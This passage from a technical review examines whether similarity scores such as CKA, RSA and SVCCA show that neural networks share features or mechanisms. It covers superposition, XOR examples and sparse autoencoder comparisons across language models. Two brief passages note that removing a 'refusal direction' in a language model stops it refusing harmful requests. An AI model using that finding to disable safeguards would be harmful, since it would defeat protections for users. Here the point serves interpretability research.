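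Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between image and text models stayed stable as the collection grew if they always compared the nearest 1% of neighbours. The trend with language-model capability also depended on the number of neighbours. With a million pairs, it disappeared when they compared ten neighbours but returned when they compared the nearest 1%. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. On this view, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was also coarse.

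Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. This explanation is compatible with the finding that models disagree on detail, but it means that overlap scores from collections of different sizes measure different things.

Koepke and colleagues found that, even with richer captions, image and text models were less similar to each other than vision models were to one another. On ImageNet photographs, image–text similarity reached 83–92% of the vision-model level by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. Longer captions increased similarity up to about 100 to 250 words and made little difference after that. The CKA percentages were higher because three principal components accounted for about 80% of CKA's weight. RSA between image and text models was 0.75 with only those three components,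 but fell to 0.55 as the smaller ones were added. Models of the same modality agreed on the fine structure, so the smaller components were not just noise.

The trend with capability may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and checked whether newer ones followed the line fitted to the models in the 2024 study. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by HellaSwag, a commonsense test, or by text prediction. The study compared the language models only with DINOv2 vision models, so the plateau could reflect a limit of DINOv2, although it appeared with all four sizes. The study did not test what happens when vision and language models improve together.

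### Translation without paired data

Another test for convergence is to translate one model's activation vectors into another's without any examples of matching vectors. The translator has to infer the matches from the overall arrangement of each set, which should be impossible if the two arrangements are unrelated.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced such a translator for text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, uses a separate adapter for each model and a shared network to map both models' vectors into a common space. In one test, the researchers translated vectors into the space of a model called GTR, then looked for the correct text among 8,192 candidates.

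| Method | Average cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |

Optimal transport matches the two sets of vectors so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 without ever ranking the correct text first, so the high average similarity is weak evidence that a translation is right. The 99% success rate is much stronger evidence, because achieving it requires telling individual texts apart.

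This result supports more detailed convergence than has been shown between image and text models. But both models here process text, and the test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts. A learned translator can also change the distances between representations, so its success does not imply a high CKA. Other researchers have matched images to words without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues point out that those studies used restricted datasets such as CIFAR-100, and argue that the results do not carry over to realistic collections.

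### Shared world or shared training?

Some agreement between networks is hard to explain by architecture or measurement, which supports the idea that they learn from a shared world. Vision models trained only on images and language models trained only on text agree on coarse neighbours far more than expected by chance, even after calibration for width and depth. The theory of co-occurrence explains how this could happen, and the colour example shows it in real data. Bangachev and colleagues also found that features extracted by sparse autoencoders are often more similar across image and text models than the original activations are, as they would expect if the models share attributes but mix them differently.

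The main alternative explanation is that the models learned from similar data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they put much of both on the internet. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising for this reason. Developers also tend to use similar architectures and objectives, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems and the available hardware could both push models towards similar representations. Wide layers, small datasets and searching for the best-matching pair of layers also increase the apparent convergence.

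Some findings fit both explanations. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The error in the models' representations seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. The researchers interpret this as models getting closer to the true structure as they train on more examples. But models trained on similar texts would also show this pattern if they were converging on the statistics of those texts.

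To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the world and the data independently. For example, they could train image and text models on a simulated world where they control which events occur together, but select the training texts so that different events occur together in them. If the text model stays close to an image model trained on unselected images, something other than co-occurrence in its own data must be causing the agreement. If its neighbours change to match the selected texts, shared data is the better explanation. Training different architectures on the same data, and the same architecture on data from unrelated sources, would show how much architecture and data each contribute to the agreement.

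The most informative test of existing models would pair increasingly capable vision and language models and measure their agreement over neighbourhoods of several sizes. It would fix the layers in advance and use agreement between models of the same modality as a reference. If models are converging on a single representation of reality, the gap between image–text and same-modality agreement should shrink as the models improve, even for very close neighbours. If they share only broad categories, agreement on the nearest 1% could keep rising while agreement on the closest few neighbours stays low.

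## Does a high score mean that two networks use the same features or mechanisms?

The convergence debate is about geometry, meaning which inputs networks place close together. A high similarity score is direct evidence only for claims about geometry. The claim that two networks use the same features is stronger, because it requires both to represent the same properties of the inputs, such as "has fur" or "names a month". The claim that they use the same mechanisms is the strongest of the three, because it requires both to get from input to output through the same intermediate steps.

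Interpretability researchers usually need two networks to share features or computation. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one language model that detects harmful requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing them. This explanation applies to another model only if that model also has such a direction and its later layers use it to determine whether the model refuses. Similar distances between inputs in the two models don't establish either condition. Even identical hidden layers can feed different outputs, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed.

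Two networks can also produce identical outputs through different steps. Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs, X and Y, is 1. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) point out in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that there are several ways to compute it. Network P in the table checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Network Q checks for X without Y and for Y without X, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

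| X, Y | Hidden layer of P (at least one, not both) | Hidden layer of Q (only X, only Y) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is only 0.2. P gives the same activations to (0, 1) and (1, 0), while Q gives the same activations to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can turn either layer into the other. Here the low score reflects a difference in mechanism, but scores can be high when networks work differently and low when they share the same features.

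### High scores between differently organised networks

RSA and CKA treat inputs as points, but we can also treat neurons as points, with one axis per input. Two neurons are then close together if they respond to the same inputs. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) call this cloud of neurons the encoding manifold and its overall shape the encoding topology. The neurons may form separate clusters, as cell types in the retina do, or a continuum of preferences, as in the mouse's primary visual cortex.

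To compare two clouds of neurons, Bertram and colleagues use the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance. If C and C′ are the tables of distances between neurons in the two clouds, and πᵢⱼ is the extent to which neuron i in one is matched with neuron j in the other, then

GW² = min Σ |Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ|² πᵢⱼπₖₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The distance is small if some soft matching of the neurons preserves the distances between them. It is then rescaled to a similarity, where 1 means the same shape.

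In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers trained two groups of 20 small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For one group, they added a term to the training loss that pushed hidden neurons towards responding to one digit each. They trained the other group, the standard networks, without this term. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. The first four rows of the table show each group's similarity to the standard networks.

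| Measure | Standard networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Encoding similarity (GW) | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the neurons used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of neurons with the same preferred digit to connect | 0.277 | 0.501 |

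RSA, CKA and Procrustes did not differ significantly between the groups, while the measures in all the other rows did. The overlap figure comes from attribution, which estimates each neuron's contribution to an answer from its activation and gradient. In the clustered networks, the sets of neurons used for different digits overlapped less. Bertram and colleagues conclude that standard similarity measures cannot show whether two networks share the same circuits.

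Bertram and colleagues deliberately changed how the neurons were organised, so their experiment is good evidence that these measures can miss such a change. This is expected, because CKA and Procrustes ignore rotations, which can change what every neuron responds to. The study did not test soft matching, which is sensitive to individual neurons and might have detected the change.

It is less clear how much the mechanism changed. The extra loss term rewarded neurons that specialise in one digit, so the attributions became more specialised partly because the training directly encouraged it. Attributions to single neurons can also change when a network uses the same directions but spreads them over its neurons differently. The drop in accuracy on blurred digits does not have this problem, but it was only 3.6 percentage points. Bertram and colleagues leave open whether deeper or normally trained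 networks can differ in this way.

Recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex show a related problem. About 5% of the neurons, chosen as the most informative, were enough to get nearly the highest possible similarity to the whole population. A high score therefore doesn't show that most neurons in one system have counterparts in the other.

### Why simple features dominate

A network may also give very different amounts of variance to features that matter equally for its task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new lists.

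In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) examine what these experiments mean for neuroscience. They report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. If each feature were a single component, CKA between two such networks would give the easy feature a hundred times the weight of the hard one. But the networks read out both features in the same way, so the difference in variance does not reflect a difference in importance.

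Part of the bias arises because networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more variance. In these networks, the easy feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it.

Another cause is that networks can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, as the XOR example shows. Its variance may be spread over several intermediate patterns. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all combinations of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. A large gap remained, but it vanished when they also trained on the hard feature first.

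The bias has a large effect on RSA. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature with networks trained on only one. Under RSA, the networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on the easy feature and very different from those trained on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. The networks trained on easy tasks could not solve the hard ones, so here the pair with less in common functionally had the higher score.

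These were mostly small networks with artificial tasks, where the researchers could make the features independent and know the correct computation. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, but the architecture, optimiser and task could weaken or reverse these biases. A high score between large models could therefore mean that they share their simplest features, but how often this happens is unknown.

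### Different geometry, similar dynamics

An older study found the reverse case, in which networks differed in geometry but solved the task in much the same way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and updates its state by

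hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the current input and hₜ₋₁ the previous state. The networks covered four architectures and two activation functions, the nonlinear functions that neurons apply.

In one task, each of three inputs occasionally sent +1 or −1, and the network had to remember the latest value from each, which gives eight possible combinations. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states the network stays in if no new signal arrives, so that h = F(h, x). They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and unstable ones that guide the network from one memory to another. They built a graph of these points by starting the network near each one many times and recording where it went.

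These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, but SVCCA grouped the networks by both, and CKA produced similar groupings. This suggests that the networks stored memories in much the same way but arranged their activations differently. A low SVCCA score between two of them would have wrongly suggested that they used different mechanisms.

Some networks trained to add up one noisy signal and ignore another had higher SVCCA similarity to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different activation function. On this task, SVCCA was more sensitive to how a network was built than to whether it could do the task.

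The networks did not share all of their structure. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function, and some architectures spread the sum over more dimensions than others. The graph comparison requires networks with the same number of fixed points, so in the memory task Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the few networks with a different number. The networks had at most 256 neurons, and their tasks were simple enough for researchers to map the main steps of the computation.

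### How superposition lowers scores

Superposition is another reason why networks with the same features can get low scores. Suppose that photographs can contain fur, wheels or petals, but only one of these at a time. Two layers of two neurons each represent all three features:

| Photograph | Layer V | Layer W |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (fur) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Lorry (wheels) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rose (petals) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

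Either layer is enough to tell which feature is present, but their linear CKA is only 0.7 because they assign the features to different directions.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate how large this effect can be. They write a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists the values of n features and A is the matrix that mixes them into m neurons, with m smaller than n. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs the CKA between layers a and b approaches

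CKA = tr(GₐG_b) / √(tr(Gₐ²) · tr(G_b²)), where G = AᵀA.

The score depends only on how each layer mixes the features, not on the features themselves. RSA based on inner products has the same limitation.

If the entries of each mixing matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, we can estimate the score:

1. The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of A_bAₐᵀ. This matrix has m² entries, and each squared entry averages n, so the total is m²n.
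2. The same calculation for a layer compared with itself gives about mn(m + n).
3. CKA is therefore about m/(m + n).

Two layers of 1,000 neurons that represent the same 10,000 features would have a CKA of only 0.09, but the features may still be recoverable. According to the theory of compressed sensing, if at most k of the n features are active at once, the number of neurons needed to recover them grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). For 20 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 124.

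Because of superposition, two networks that share fewer features can score higher than two that share more. If two layers share a fraction u of their features, the same calculation gives a score of about u · m/(m + n). Two layers of 5,000 neurons that share half of their 10,000 features would score 0.17, which is higher than the 0.09 for the smaller layers that share all of them. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. Larger models might therefore look more alike partly because they compress their features less.

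Independent random mixing is a worst case. Networks with similar architectures and training may mix their features in related ways, and Khosla and Williams found that the axes of separately trained networks match better than chance. The calculation also ignores the tendency of real features to occur together. The formula therefore shows how low a score can fall when two networks have the same features, but not how much superposition lowers the scores of real networks.

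The 2025 study *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* tried to measure the effect in trained networks, starting with small networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different starting weights arranged their shared features differently. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons. This raised the soft matching score considerably with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it with 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had few features in common.

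Results for image networks trained on ImageNet were also mixed. The soft matching score between two vision transformers rose in both layers tested. Between two ResNet50 networks, it rose in a deep layer but fell in a middle one. Linear regression generally improved when it predicted one network's neurons from the other network's autoencoder features. Predicting one autoencoder's features from the other's usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because both autoencoders introduce errors.

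The researchers compared these scores with those from random autoencoders to check that the gains did not come only from more dimensions and sparser activations. They could not rule out that the trained autoencoders construct new features instead of recovering the ones the network uses.

A test by Liu and colleagues on the vision models DINO and CLIP is harder to interpret. Autoencoder features from one model usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But Liu and colleagues had trained the autoencoders jointly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features, so some of this improvement is what they trained for. The autoencoders also had twice as many features as the layers had neurons, which gives the regression more predictors.

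### Comparing features across language models

Another approach is to compare the features themselves. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on different language models. Features have no common order, so they must be paired before their arrangement can be compared:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each autoencoder feature responds to each token.
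2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features share a partner.
4. Collect the decoder vectors of the remaining features. A feature's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the model's activations when it is active.
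5. Compare the two sets of vectors with SVCCA and RSA, then repeat with random pairings as a baseline.

The rows of the matrices are now features instead of inputs. A high RSA score means that features far apart in one model also tend to be far apart in the other.

Middle layers gave the highest scores. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though still far above its baseline of 0.0004. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular concepts. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, features for countries scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

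This procedure selects for agreement, because it pairs each feature with its best match and then typically keeps only about 20% of the pairs. Filtering out the uninformative tokens raised the scores significantly. The random baseline does not repeat the matching or the filtering, so it does not correct for them. In a comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, only 7% of the pairs remained, with an SVCCA score of 0.3. Such a score describes only the selected features, so it does not measure the similarity of the whole models.

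However, the selection does not guarantee a high score, because the pairing uses activations and the score uses decoder vectors. Lan and colleagues note that pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. The high scores are therefore evidence that some features with similar activations also have similarly arranged decoder vectors.

The SVCCA scores may describe only a small part of that arrangement. For a group of n features, the random baselines are close to 0.8/√(n − 1), which is the average absolute correlation between two random columns of n numbers. Averaging over several canonical correlations would give higher baselines, so each score may be based on only one direction in each model. This would help explain why the RSA scores, which use all the distances between features, were so much lower.

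The models also had to use the same tokeniser, and most pairs came from the same model family. Similar training data could explain much of their agreement.

### Naming what is shared

A single score does not show which features two networks have in common. Lan and colleagues point to crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of features for several models, with a separate decoder vector for each model. A feature that helps reconstruct the activations of two models may be shared by them, while one that helps with only one model may be specific to it. Researchers can try to name the concept a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Kondapaneni and colleagues used a concept-based approach to find shared and unique visual concepts in image models.

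This output is more useful for carrying over an explanation from one network to another, because a researcher can check whether the feature the explanation depends on is present. It is also easier to correct. If a feature labelled "months" also responds to people called April, a researcher may notice the mistake by looking at a few examples, but could not detect it from a score of 0.7.

But a missing feature is weak evidence that two models differ. Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so the difference may come from the autoencoders. One control is to train two autoencoders on the same model and count the features they don't share. Only a clearly larger count between models suggests that the models differ. Training a single set of features for both models avoids having to match features between them, but it can favour shared features, as in the DINO and CLIP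 test.

### Testing shared mechanisms by intervention

Even a correctly matched feature may play different roles in two networks. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard under which activations represent information only if researchers can decode it from them and changing the activations changes behaviour in the expected way. Similarity scores and feature matching address at most the first requirement.

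Intervening on the XOR networks reveals a difference in mechanism that no comparison of their ordinary outputs could detect. If we set the "only X" neuron in Q to 0, the output changes from 1 to 0 for the input 1, 0 and stays the same for all other inputs. No change that depends only on P's hidden activations can have this effect, because P has the same activations for 1, 0 and 0, 1.

For larger models, researchers could change matched features by a comparable amount in both networks and check whether the outputs change in the same way on the same inputs. Changes of the same size in random directions provide a baseline, since any large enough change will affect the output. Model stitching is also an intervention, but it replaces a whole layer, so it cannot show which features the receiving network uses.

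Lan and colleagues cite research that found directions controlling refusal in 13 language models. These directions are better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high CKA score, because they affect the same behaviour in each model. But this evidence mainly concerns what happens after a model has represented a request as one to refuse. The models may recognise harmful requests in different ways, just as P and Q reach the same answer from different checks. To test that, researchers would have to intervene on the earlier features that activate the refusal direction.

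Interventions can also mislead. A large change may produce activations that never occur in normal use, a problem that Balogh and Jelasity also found with task-trained stitching. Small changes, or activations copied from the same network's response to another input, reduce this risk. The result also depends on the inputs tested. The standard and clustered digit networks were equally accurate on ordinary digits and differed in accuracy only when the images were blurred.

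Computation can also be hard to recognise in activations. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is correct, but the numbers the computer processes look unrelated to the original data. Two such systems could carry out the same steps on the same data with different keys, and a similarity measure would show little or no similarity between their encrypted values.
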